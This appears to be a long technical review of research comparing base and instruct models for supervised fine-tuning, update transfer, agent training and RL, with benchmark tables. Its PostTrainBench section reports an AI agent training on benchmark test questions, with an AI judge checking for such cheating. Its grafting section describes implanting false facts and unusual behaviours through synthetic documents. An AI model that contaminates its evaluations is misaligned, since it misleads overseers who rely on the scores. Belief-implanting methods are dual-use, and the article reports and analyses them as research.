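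The jointly written solutions make that reading hard to defend. They raised Qwen3-8B to 25.4, almost 18 points above the base model, so the post-trained weights could still improve a good deal with suitable examples.

The two models take turns writing a joint solution. Qwen3-8B supplies connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and GPT-OSS-120B supplies the steps that solve the problem. At each turn, a model generates up to 20 tokens, and a small classifier cuts the text off where the other model should take over. Qwen3-8B then writes the final answer, but GPT-OSS-120B contributes about 78% of the tokens.

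Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to style. Qwen3-8B already has its own way of writing out a solution, and training on unfamiliar connecting phrases changes patterns unrelated to solving the problem. Familiar wording isn't enough, however. Qwen3-8B's OJBench score fell to 14.2 after training on solutions it had written itself with a reference answer from the stronger model.

Solution length could also matter. In a direct test of the two ways of writing solutions, the joint method scored 11 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B alone when both had a limit of 40,000 tokens. With 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B was slightly ahead. The fine-tuned models had the 40,000-token limit in their tests, so a model that had learned to write longer solutions may have run out of tokens.

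The final gap of 18 points doesn't measure learning speed either. Qwen3-8B's developers had already trained it extensively, and the joint solutions suited its style. Huang and colleagues conclude that giving up this earlier training does more harm than the risk of forgetting. That seems right for someone who wants the best programming model from 80,000 examples.

### Learning on the base weights and moving the update

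A different proposal tries to get the benefits of both models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, describe the base model as a good learner with poor general behaviour. They fine-tune it, record how much each weight changed, and add those changes to the instruct model. If $W_B$ and $W_I$ are the base and instruct weights, and $W_B'$ is the base weights after fine-tuning, the new model has weights

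$$W_I' = W_I + (W_B' - W_B).$$

Suppose one weight is 0.200 in the base model and 0.207 in the instruct model. Fine-tuning the base model moves the weight to 0.204, a change of +0.004. Adding that change to the instruct weight gives 0.207 + 0.004 = 0.211. Partial adaptation instead mixes the two released models without training on a new task.

The method depends on the base and instruct models having similar weights. Wu and colleagues measure the difference by adding up the absolute differences between the two sets of weights and dividing by the sum of the absolute weights in both models. The result is 0 for identical models and averages 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B. An update that lowers the loss when applied to the base weights therefore has a fair chance of also helping when applied to the instruct weights.

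They tested this on seven models with 2,000 examples of general instructions, using 19 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and knowledge. Direct tuning changed the average score by −2.3 to +1.2 points, while the transferred update raised it for every model, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. The Qwen3-4B instruct model scored 68.0 before either update, 65.7 after direct tuning and 69.4 after transfer. On Llama 3.1 8B, direct tuning did almost as well as transfer, scoring 56.0 against 56.2.

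The advantage was less reliable in another group's experiments. In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) tuned four pairs of models on 2,000 worked maths solutions and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks, averaging accuracy over 16 sampled answers per problem. The table includes Shadow-FT and their own variant, GIFT.

| Instruct model | Untuned | Direct SFT | Shadow-FT | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
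| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.5 | 8.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 19.7 |

Direct tuning roughly halved three of the four scores. Shadow-FT avoided most of that loss but hardly improved on the untuned models, and it made Qwen2.5 7B worse. Ruan and colleagues found the same at all six sizes of Qwen2.5 they tried, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, which they note amplifies the harm from direct tuning.

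GIFT also trains the base model and moves the update, but it gives some tokens more weight than others. If the instruct model assigns probability $q_t$ to the $t$-th token of an example solution, GIFT minimises

$$-\sum_t q_t \log p_B(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p_B$ is the probability from the base model in training. A token with $q_t = 0.9$ counts 18 times as much as one with $q_t = 0.05$. In ordinary SFT, tokens that the instruct model finds unlikely supply about 80% of the total loss. GIFT reduces their share to about 30%.

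So GIFT gets its gains partly by learning less from the tokens that are most unfamiliar to the instruct model. That may be sensible when those tokens mostly reflect differences in wording, but it would be a handicap on a task whose essential steps are new. The main comparison also omits direct tuning of the instruct model with the same token weights, so it doesn't show how much of GIFT's lead over direct SFT comes from training the base model and how much from the weighting.

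### Forgetting and learning are different measurements

Wu and colleagues take these results to show that instruct models have lost some capacity to learn. They argue that an instruct model's existing ability to follow instructions interferes with new knowledge. But the benchmarks in these experiments mostly test things the instruct model could already do, such as school maths and short programs. A lower score after direct tuning shows that training disturbed those skills, but it doesn't measure how well the model learned the examples.

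The training curves are ambiguous too. When Wu and colleagues began tuning the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-8B, the instruct version's loss was 22.6% higher, and its gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, was 3.25 times larger. After 61 steps, the gap in loss had narrowed to 2.4%. They interpret these results as resistance to learning.

By the same numbers, the instruct model's loss fell further. If the base model's loss had fallen from 1.00 to 0.80, the instruct model's would have fallen from 1.23 to 0.82. The instruct model presumably started higher because the examples were unlike the text it normally produces. Some of its improvement may be easy adjustment to the examples' wording, so the larger fall doesn't prove faster learning. Still, a model that couldn't adapt would be unlikely to improve this much.

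A better test uses a task on which the untuned instruct model does badly, and then measures performance on new examples of that task. Wu and colleagues ran something close to this with 10,000 questions about charts, using models that accept images:

| Model | Untuned | Direct tuning | Transferred update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.4 | 53.5 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.9 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 22.1 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
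| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 30.9 | 79.9 | 80.6 |

Direct tuning improved the scores by 16 to 52 points. Moving an update from the base model gained at most 3.5 points more than direct tuning, and on one model it did slightly worse. Some of the improvement probably came from learning the expected answer format, as in most such experiments. But if instruction tuning had seriously reduced these models' capacity to learn from examples, the reduction should have been visible in these results.

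In their medical experiment, Wu and colleagues tuned the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 1,000 medical reasoning examples. The base model's average on medical questions rose from 29.5 to 30.1, while the instruct model's fell from 32.2 to 31.4. The base model gained more from direct tuning, but the instruct model still had the higher final score. Transferring the base model's update to the original instruct model raised that model's average to 34.9. Oddly, the update added 2.7 points to the instruct model's average but only 0.6 to that of the base model, on which it was trained.

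Researchers have since used the method to change what a model treats as true. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this grafting in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They train a base model on synthetic documents that describe an altered world, then add the resulting update to the post-trained model. They wanted to avoid the side effects of training the post-trained model directly, such as treating unrelated invented companies as real.

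Grafting greatly reduced those side effects, but direct training often taught the intended material more strongly. When the researchers taught Qwen3-14B five false facts, its belief in them reached 93 out of 100 with direct training and 82 with grafting. In a separate test, the documents described unusual behaviours for Llama 3.3 70B to adopt. Its score for how clearly it showed them rose from 27.2 to 74.6 with direct training and only to 42.5 with grafting, though a later stage of training almost closed that gap. These tests measured beliefs and dispositions, and reasoning skills may not behave the same way. Still, the post-trained models learned the new material readily, and the problem was how much else changed in the process.

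Transfer isn't special to base models, either. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues took the weight changes that fine-tuning had made to Llama 3.0 8B and added them to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Without further training, accuracy rose by 46.9% on a test of instruction following and by 15.7% on a coding benchmark. An update learned on one set of weights can evidently work on a similar set. Shadow-FT's success therefore shows that the base and instruct weights are compatible, and that learning an update on other weights can protect existing skills. To show that the instruct model had lost capacity, researchers would also need to show that it learns the new task less well even under the best direct training they could find.

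### Ten hours for one model and none for the other

A base model that beats an official instruct model after fine-tuning may look more adaptable. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a base model, a benchmark to improve on, and ten hours on one GPU. One agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, raised Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a test of function calling, where the model has to turn a request into a correct call to a piece of software. Google's own instruct version scores 67%. Another small base model, SmolLM3-3B, reached 91%, compared with 84% for its official instruct version.

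Rank and colleagues note that Google trained its instruct model for conversation, coding, many languages and much else, whereas the agent had only one benchmark to target. Each question in the test also asks for just one call, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of learning to chain several steps.

There is also some doubt about the training data, because the public files for this benchmark include a "train" subset that contains the test questions. The same agent trained on test data in function-calling runs for three of the four base models in the study. A separate AI judge checked for such cheating, and any run it caught received the untrained model's score. The 89% run presumably passed that check, but the researchers warn that their judge can miss cases.

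The wins were also rare. Across four base models and seven benchmarks, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official instruct models and 7.5% for the base models before fine-tuning. The agent's average depends as much on how well the agent trains models as on how well the models learn. The rules allowed agents to fine-tune only the base models, so there is no score for Google's instruct model after the same ten hours of training on function calling.

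## Which model makes the better agent after training?

Most of the tasks so far called for a single response. An agent acts, reads the result and acts again, so it also has to learn when to use a tool and when to stop. Direct comparisons of base and instruct models on such tasks have mixed results. Among search agents trained with RL, the base model did better at 14 billion parameters and worse at 3 billion, while at 7 billion the result depended on the RL algorithm. An agent for answering questions about tables did better when it started from an instruct model. The difference was much larger in software repair, where a model that had already practised fixing bugs needed one forty-eighth as much example data, but that practice was very different from general instruction tuning.

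### One search episode, step by step

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used RL to train models to answer factual questions with a search engine. Under their prompt, the model puts its reasoning, its search queries and its final answer inside three different kinds of tag. One of their example questions asks in which city and state the singer behind Curious, a women's perfume, was born. A model trained from Qwen2.5 7B Base handled it like this:

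1. It wrote that it needed to find the singer's birthplace, then wrote the query "Curious fragrance information".
2. The surrounding software paused the model at the closing search tag, looked up the query in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and pasted the best-matching passages into the text. The top one named Britney Spears.
3. The model searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and got a passage that mentioned McComb, Mississippi.
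4. It searched once more, for the location of McComb, although it already had what it needed.
5. It wrote "McComb, Mississippi" inside the answer tags, which ended the episode.

During training, a simple program then compares the answer with the reference. An exact match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The limit is four actions, so three searches and an answer used all four. A model trained without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

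The reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't distinguish useful steps from useless ones. GRPO, here with five attempts at each question, raises the probability of everything the model wrote in an attempt that scores above the group's average, including a needless third search. PPO, which Jin and colleagues used by default, uses a second network to predict the reward throughout each attempt, and the advantage is the actual reward minus that prediction.

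As in SFT on trajectories, the update excludes the text that the tool returned. When the researchers included the retrieved passages in the update, the 7B base model's average score fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

The reward gives no credit for using the tags correctly, but a model that doesn't use them never earns any reward. This puts a base model at a disadvantage early on. In the first 100 steps of training, the 7B base model mostly learned to drop filler text, and its reward rose only slightly. After that it began to search more often, and its reward rose much faster.

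### Search agents at three sizes

Jin and colleagues trained base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 for 500 steps on questions from two datasets, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, then tested them on seven. NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA contain general factual questions. The other four are multi-hop, which means that the model needs the result of one lookup to make the next, as with the perfume. These are the percentages of exact matches after training with PPO:

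| Dataset | 3B base | 3B instruct | 7B base | 7B instruct | 14B base | 14B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 40.6 | 34.1 | 48.0 | 39.3 | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 54.5 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 67.6 | 66.0 |
| PopQA | 43.5 | 37.8 | 45.7 | 39.7 | 48.0 | 44.2 |
| HotpotQA | 28.4 | 32.4 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 46.8 | 43.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.3 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 41.4 | 47.0 | 37.9 |
| MuSiQue | 4.9 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 14.6 | 24.1 | 21.0 |
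| Bamboogle | 8.8 | 26.4 | 43.2 | 36.8 | 52.8 | 48.0 |
| Average | 30.3 | 32.5 | 43.1 | 38.5 | 47.9 | 43.3 |

The 14B base model outscores the 14B instruct model on every dataset, and its average is 4.6 points higher (47.9% versus 43.3%). At 7B, the base model leads on six datasets, and its average is also 4.6 points higher. The 7B base model does about as well as the 14B instruct model.

Jin and colleagues nevertheless describe the final performance of the two kinds of model as very similar. They base this on training reward at 3B and 7B, where the instruct models started higher and improved faster, but the base models later caught up. They report the 14B test scores without discussing the gap between the base and instruct models.

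The 3B result is less clear than its average suggests. The instruct model's 2.2-point lead comes entirely from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions but counts as much as any other dataset in the average. Without it, the base model would lead 33.9% to 33.5%. However, the base model leads on all three general datasets and trails on all four multi-hop ones, and the same split appears with GRPO. At this size, the instruct model seems to have learned to handle multi-step questions better.

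Jin and colleagues also trained each model with RL to answer the same questions from memory, without a search engine. The base models did only slightly better, averaging 0.5 points higher at 3B and 7B and 1.8 points higher at 14B. Most of the larger base models' advantage therefore appeared only when they had to learn to search.

### When the training recipe changes the winner

The choice of RL algorithm reverses the 7B result. These are the averages over the seven datasets:

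| Model size | PPO, base | PPO, instruct | GRPO, base | GRPO, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 30.3 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 33.6 |
| 7B | 43.1 | 38.5 | 35.0 | 39.6 |

With GRPO, the 7B instruct model beats the base model on all seven datasets. The instruct model's average hardly depends on the algorithm, but the base model's average is eight points lower with GRPO. Instability may explain the drop, because GRPO's reward tended to collapse after many steps. When a run failed, the researchers tested the last usable checkpoint. They also trained the 7B base model using GRPO with one attempt per question instead of five, which removes the comparison within a group. Its average rose from 35.0% to 41.0%, above the instruct model's 39.6% with five attempts.

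The number of passages returned per search also matters. With PPO, the same 7B base model averaged 37.5% with one passage, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. Jin and colleagues report one score for each condition, with no number of runs or error bars, so it's hard to judge how much a second run with identical settings might differ. Having seven datasets doesn't help much, because all seven scores for a condition come from the same trained model, and a lucky training run could raise them all.

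A February 2026 attempt to reproduce these results gives some idea of how uncertain they are. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, followed the original setup with PPO and reached 40.3% at 7B and 28.9% at 3B. They seem to have used base models, for which the published scores were 43.1% and 30.3%. They report that another group also failed to match the published scores. The 7B shortfall of 2.8 points is more than half the original gap between base and instruct.

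Xu and colleagues then removed the prompt's requirement that the model write out its reasoning whenever it receives new information. This raised the averages to 42.2% and 29.7% and made training more stable. Under the original prompt, some training runs eventually went wrong, and the model filled its output with reasoning tags. Asked when the first Curious George book came out, one such model found the year 1941 in its search results, then repeated it in tag after tag without giving an answer.

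With the new prompt, the 7B averages were 42.2% for PPO, 43.3% for GRPO and 43.7% for REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. GRPO still collapsed often, but its score was far above the 35.0% that Jin and colleagues reported for the base model. Evidently, a base model trained with a poor recipe can score far below what it could reach with a better one. Xu and colleagues didn't compare base and instruct models, so it isn't clear which would gain more from these changes.

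Their 3B model settled on one search per question with all three algorithms, however many facts the question required. This may explain the split at 3B. If the original 3B base model also searched only once, it would have done poorly on multi-hop questions, and an instruct model that kept searching would have outperformed it on them. Nobody checked how many searches the original models made.

The 14B result is the best evidence here for starting from a base model, since the base model's lead is fairly large and bigger models are closer to what a developer would use. But it comes from one model family and one algorithm, and at 7B, changing the algorithm changed which starting model did better.

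### A table agent that favoured the instruct model

In *TableMind*, Jiang, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a more lasting advantage for instruction tuning. Their agent answers questions about tables by writing Python code, running it and examining the output. In one example, it had to find the difference in seconds between a marathon runner's best and worst Olympic times. It first extracted the two times. The output showed that they were stored as text, so the agent wrote a second piece of code to convert and subtract them.

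Jiang and colleagues ran their RL procedure on a base model and an instruct model. The instruct model started with a much higher reward, stayed ahead throughout, and levelled off at a higher and steadier reward. They suggest that its training could focus on improving tool use, while the base model also had to learn to follow the task's instructions.

A higher reward isn't quite the same as more correct answers in this case. The total reward adds 1 for a valid format, 1 for a correct answer, and a bonus for using tools:

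$$R_{\text{tool}} = e^{-0.05s}\left(0.5\,I - 0.01N^2\right).$$

Here $s$ is the training step, $I$ is 1 if at least one tool call succeeded and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of turns with a tool call. An attempt with one successful call gets a bonus of 0.49 at the start of training but only about 0.003 by step 100. The bonus can therefore explain some of the early gap but hardly any of a late one. Format could still matter, because a badly formatted answer loses as much reward as a wrong one.

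The comparison consists of reward curves, with no test scores for the base model, so we can't tell how large the difference would be on new questions. The models' earlier training may also matter. The finished TableMind agent started from Qwen3-8B, which had already had extensive training in reasoning. If that was also the instruct model in this comparison, it had more relevant training than the Qwen2.5 instruct models that Jin and colleagues used. That could explain why instruction tuning helped one agent and not the other, even if the models were equally able to learn.

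### A base model and an instruct model from different families

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained search agents from Qwen2.5 7B Base and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two stages of RL. The first stage, on 350 questions, rewarded the model for searching and for correct formatting, whether or not its answer was right. The second, on about 8,100 questions, rewarded good answers. On three multi-hop datasets, the agent trained from the Qwen base model averaged 60.6% and the one trained from the Llama instruct model averaged 58.2%. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

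The base model's small lead may not come from its lack of instruction tuning, because Qwen and Llama also differ in their pre-training data, their size and much else. The researchers also trained them with different settings, applying a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model to Llama but not to Qwen. They chose the training questions by how many attempts an instruct model from the Qwen family needed to answer them, so the difficulty of the set may have suited Qwen better.

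Song and colleagues' SFT results add to the doubt. After they fine-tuned both models on the same search trajectories, the Qwen base model scored 50.1% and the other model 48.2%, nearly the same margin as after RL. A Qwen instruct model had also generated those trajectories. The base model may well have scored higher in both tests because it was a Qwen model.

The difference is also small beside the effects of other choices. The second stage scored an answer by the words it shared with the reference:

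$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}.$$

If the model answers "President James Madison" and the reference is "James Madison", the reward is $2 \times 2/(3+2)$, or 0.8. Rewarding exact matches instead cut the Qwen model's average from 60.6% to 39.7%, a drop about nine times the gap between the two models. With a different RL setup, however, Xu and colleagues found that exact matching beat $F_1$ until they penalised the model for failing to search or answer. Song and colleagues would have needed to run the same training on Qwen's instruct version or Llama's base version to isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

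### Prior practice at fixing software

*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how quickly different starting models adapt to agent work, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from software projects. The agent reads the report, explores the code, writes a script that reproduces the bug, edits the program and runs its tests, in up to 100 turns. A solution counts if the edited program passes the project's own tests.

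Before any agent training, they had taught a model the parts of this job separately. In this simpler workflow, the model receives a problem report and picks out the files that need changing. It then receives those files and writes either a fix or a test that exposes the bug. It never decides for itself what to do next. The experiment used four checkpoints from successive stages of this training, all derived from Qwen2.5-72B Base:

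| Starting point | Training added at this stage | Turns after which further turns help less |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | About 50 |
| Continually pre-trained | About 150 billion tokens of code changes, reasoning and simulated agent work | About 60 |
| SFT | Worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 | About 70 |
| RL | Practice at writing fixes and tests, rewarded when they worked | Beyond 70 |

(The last column shows how the agents behaved after the full agent training.)

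Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned each checkpoint on recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing the agent version of the job. They had 5,016 of these trajectories and formed nested subsets of 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. They also tested every checkpoint with no fine-tuning and after a single update. The results give nearly a full curve of the score $S(n)$ for each starting point.

The base checkpoint reached its best single-attempt score with the full set, about $1.5 \times 2^{28}$ tokens, or 403 million. The RL checkpoint matched that score with $2^{23}$ tokens, or 8.4 million:

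$$\frac{1.5 \times 2^{28}}{2^{23}} = 1.5 \times 2^5 = 48.$$

So 100 trajectories did as much for the RL checkpoint as 5,016 did for the base checkpoint.

The base checkpoint didn't catch up with more data, at least within this budget. The researchers ran each fully trained agent three times on the 500 problems. The agent from the base checkpoint succeeded in 578 of its 1,500 attempts (roughly 39%), and the one from the RL checkpoint succeeded in 718 (roughly 48%). If the agents had submitted their first fix without testing it, they would have succeeded in 484 and 605 attempts, respectively. Better first fixes therefore account for 121 of the RL agent's 140 additional successes, and better testing and revision account for only 19.

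One problem illustrates the value of revision. An update to a mathematics library gave certain objects an attribute they shouldn't have, because a parent class lacked a setting. All four agents reproduced the bug, but their first fixes failed. The agent from the RL checkpoint then wrote a script to print the setting for every parent class, found the one that lacked it, and corrected it. The other three kept switching between the wrong files. This is a single example that the researchers picked, but the agent had to gather new evidence after a failure, which the simpler workflow doesn't allow.

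The SFT checkpoint behaved less predictably. With no agent training it did better than the RL checkpoint, perhaps because RL had tied that checkpoint more closely to the format of the simpler workflow. But its performance dropped significantly after training on 200 trajectories. With larger training sets it recovered to about the level of the RL checkpoint. Yang and colleagues suggest that the SFT checkpoint had memorised one narrow pattern from the 200 examples, while the RL checkpoint had skills that carried over better. But the drop occurs at only one training-set size, so an unlucky training run could also explain it.

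Most of the saving probably came from continual pre-training. The continually pre-trained checkpoint did worse than the SFT and RL checkpoints with little or no agent data, but roughly matched them at 200 trajectories. SFT and RL helped mainly when there was very little data or episodes were long. Both checkpoints adapted at least roughly as well as the one they came from, so post-training does not always make a model less able to learn.

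However, these stages all trained the model in software repair, and they included four passes over about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent work. General instruction tuning teaches a model to write emails, answer questions and refuse dangerous requests, and little of that helps it locate a faulty line of code. Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B Instruct to generate some of their training data, but it wasn't one of the four starting points. The experiment therefore tests the effect of related post-training and doesn't show how the official instruct model would have compared with the base model.

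The 48-fold figure also measures only weak transfer, meaning that it leaves out the earlier training. Continual pre-training alone used about 370 times as many tokens as the full set of agent trajectories. The advantage was also smaller on newer problems and on programs in nine other languages, where the base checkpoint came closer to the others as the agent data increased.

### Learning skills and alignment together

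Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why general-purpose models make poor starting points for agents. They argue that agent training usually has to teach the model skills, such as planning a search, choosing a tool and recovering from a failed call, while also aligning its behavior with expert demonstrations. A model that lacks the skills must learn both at once, and the two goals conflict. With a limited number of complete trajectories to imitate, it may copy particular sequences of actions without learning how to choose between them.

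Base models and models trained only to chat both lack agent skills. Su and colleagues propose teaching these skills through continual pre-training, before fine-tuning. They trained AgentFounder from Qwen3-30B-A3B Base on about 200 billion tokens of agent data and reasoning text, then on 100 billion more with longer passages. They still applied ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) afterwards, so their approach isn't an argument against instruction tuning.

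They produced much of this text without running any tools, because doing so would have been too expensive at that scale. For one kind of data, they collected facts about a subject and had a model turn them into a difficult question. From facts about Paris, for example, it asked which buyer at the 2025 air show had placed equal numbers of firm orders and options (Riyadh Air, with 25 of each). A model then wrote a plan and a first tool call, and another model discarded plans that were unlikely to find the necessary facts. For the other kind, they took old trajectories and added alternative actions at each step, followed by the action originally chosen and its result, so that each trajectory became a series of decisions.

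To test the remedy, AgentFounder's developers fine-tuned the original base model and their own base model on the same examples, using three sets of SFT data (A, B and C) in turn. They then compared the resulting models on four benchmarks. The two BrowseComp tests, one in English and one in Chinese, require finding obscure facts on the web. GAIA covers general assistant tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions.

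| SFT data | Starting point | BrowseComp, English | BrowseComp, Chinese | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Qwen3 base | 26.9 | 29.8 | 67.0 | 23.5 |
| A | AgentFounder base | 31.4 | 35.6 | 72.8 | 30.4 |
| B | Qwen3 base | 28.6 | 35.6 | 71.8 | 27.0 |
| B | AgentFounder base | 39.9 | 43.3 | 72.8 | 31.5 |
| C | Qwen3 base | 24.5 | 36.7 | 68.9 | 27.9 |
| C | AgentFounder base | 38.8 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 28.9 |

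The additional pre-training helped in all 12 comparisons, by about six points on average. Some of the gains are tiny. The one-point improvement on GAIA with data set B amounts to a single question out of 103. But the gains on BrowseComp are larger and fairly consistent.

Smaller experiments, with 50 billion tokens and SFT data A, show what contributed to the gains. The generated questions and plans raised the English BrowseComp score from 26.9 to 31.4 and the Chinese score from 29.8 to 37.0. Adding the rewritten trajectories left the English score unchanged, raised the Chinese score by 3.1 points and lowered the GAIA score by 2.9 points, or three questions. Splitting the training into two stages, so that long examples didn't have to be cut short, added about three points on average. With the same SFT data, the two-stage run scored at least as high on all three tests as the run with the full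 300 billion tokens, although Su and colleagues report that average scores rose steadily with more training data.

None of this directly tests the supposed conflict between skills and alignment. AgentFounder was trained on 300 billion more tokens of relevant text than the model it beat, and that alone could explain the difference. A more direct test would train two models on the same material and change only whether the skills are taught before alignment or alongside it.

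Both starting points were also base models, so the experiment doesn't compare a base model with an instruct model. Su and colleagues do report that Qwen's own post-trained model of the same size, when given tools, scored 0.5 on the English BrowseComp test and 35.9 on GAIA, far below the original base model after agent SFT. But the post-trained model hadn't had the agent SFT, so its low scores show how much agent training helped. They don't show how well it would have responded to the same examples.

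### A little instruction tuning before RL

Developers can also lightly fine-tune a base model themselves before RL, instead of using it untouched or starting from the official instruct version. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *rStar2-Agent*, giving a 14-billion-parameter base model only a light round of SFT. They used examples that taught the model to follow instructions, call a Python tool and format its answers, and deliberately left out long reasoning.

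The researchers give two reasons for this. Heavy SFT on worked reasoning might make the model overfit to the examples, and a model that starts with short answers has more freedom to develop its own way of reasoning during RL. The approach also reduced the compute needed for training, because they could cap responses at 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, while some other projects allowed 48,000 or more.

After 510 steps of RL, which took a week on 64 GPUs, the model scored 80.6% on the 2024 edition of a competition mathematics exam and 69.8% on the 2025 edition. DeepSeek-R1, a model almost 50 times its size that reasons without tools, scored 79.8% and 70.0%. This shows that a lightly tuned base model can become a strong agent, but the scores come from only one starting model and also depended on changes to the RL method. Rewarding only the final answer also rewards mistakes made along the way, as with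 the needless query in the search episode. With ordinary GRPO, 10% to 15% of the tool calls in correct solutions still contained errors late in training. Shang and colleagues therefore generated extra attempts and kept the successful ones with the fewest tool errors, along with a varied sample of failures.

Jiang and colleagues also used only a small amount of SFT, training their table agent on 200 trajectories before RL. Leaving out this stage lowered the agent's final scores. More examples also helped, but repeating the same ones didn't. On WikiTQ, a test based on Wikipedia tables, the agent answered 55.4% of the questions correctly after one pass over the 200 trajectories and 51.7% after two. With one pass followed by RL, it reached 76.8%.

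## Does supervised tuning leave less room for reinforcement learning?

In mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers, SFT before RL sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. It helps most when the base model rarely solves the problems unaided. But many passes over the same examples can raise a model's score right after SFT and still leave it worse after RL. Most experiments on this question start from one checkpoint and vary the SFT, so they isolate its effect better than comparing a released base model with its instruct version does. Most don't test the preference training that instruct models have often also had.

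### What DeepSeek and Meta did

Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero by RL directly from DeepSeek-V3 Base. They skipped SFT partly because they worried that human reasoning patterns might limit exploration. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), their technical report, also argues more specifically that answers written by people often leave out the points where the writer checks a step or reconsiders, so a model that imitates them may not learn to do either.

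R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, the team started again from the base model with SFT on thousands of examples in a more conversational style. RL followed, then a broader round of SFT and more RL. These are the scores, in percent, on two maths competitions (AIME and CNMO), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a coding benchmark (LiveCodeBench):

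| Training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only (R1-Zero) | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| First SFT only | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| First SFT, then RL | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Final R1, after further SFT and RL | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The model in the second row hadn't had any RL yet, so its scores don't show that SFT did damage. The base model had also started at 15.6% on AIME before RL. The first and third rows make a fairer comparison, because both models had one stage of RL. RL without SFT did better in maths and science, while RL after SFT did better in coding. The final R1 was still nine points behind R1-Zero on CNMO.

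The two RL stages differed, though, in ways that could each explain part of the gap. Late in R1-Zero's training, the team doubled the limit on answer length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped. R1's first RL stage used a limit of 32,768. It also rewarded the model for staying in one language, which lowered performance slightly in a separate test.

Meta reports in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the post that announced its Llama 4 models, that SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model", restricting exploration during RL and lowering accuracy, especially in reasoning, coding and maths. Meta therefore used Llama models to judge the difficulty of its SFT examples and discarded more than half of them as too easy. It did light SFT on the rest, then RL, then light DPO. For Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters, it discarded 95% of the SFT data.

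The post does not compare scores with and without this change, so the warning is based on experience rather than an experiment that others can check. Meta also made several changes at once, using a smaller, harder set of SFT data and harder RL problems. Despite their doubts about SFT, both companies used a modest amount of it before RL in the models they meant for users.

### A better SFT score and a worse final model

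Developers often pick the SFT checkpoint with the best test score and start RL from it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether this is a good rule. They used more than a million GPU hours to train hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They trained each model with SFT on worked maths solutions and then with RL, using GRPO, on maths problems. They varied the number of examples, the number of passes over them and the kind of solution, and measured average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

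The experiment's three starting models were Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base. The first two were already instruction-tuned, so for them the experiment tests the effect of additional, specialised SFT.

Llama checkpoints that scored higher after SFT tended to score higher after RL, but the SFT score was an unreliable way to choose between them. It explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL, a correlation of about 0.66.

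Repeated training on the same examples was one cause of the mismatch. Mistral's score after SFT kept rising for up to four passes over the data, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. Kang and colleagues also report that eight passes gave a better score after SFT than two, but a visibly worse one after RL. On Qwen3-4B-Base, SFT greatly improved the score before RL, but the score after RL fell with more passes.

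In most of the experiments, two passes over half the examples did better than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

New examples had a different effect from repeated ones. As the researchers added more of them, Mistral's score rose both before and after RL. Qwen's score before RL also rose, but its score after RL stayed about the same. Qwen3-4B-Base may already have learned much of what these examples teach during pre-training, though the researchers didn't test this.

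The choice of examples also mattered. Training on the shortest solutions raised the Llama model's score quickly during SFT, probably because they resembled what it already wrote, but after RL it scored well below models trained on randomly chosen solutions. SFT harmed Qwen most often, yet Qwen's best final score came after SFT on 10,000 of the longest solutions and 10,000 of the shortest. SFT on the longest alone also improved its final score.

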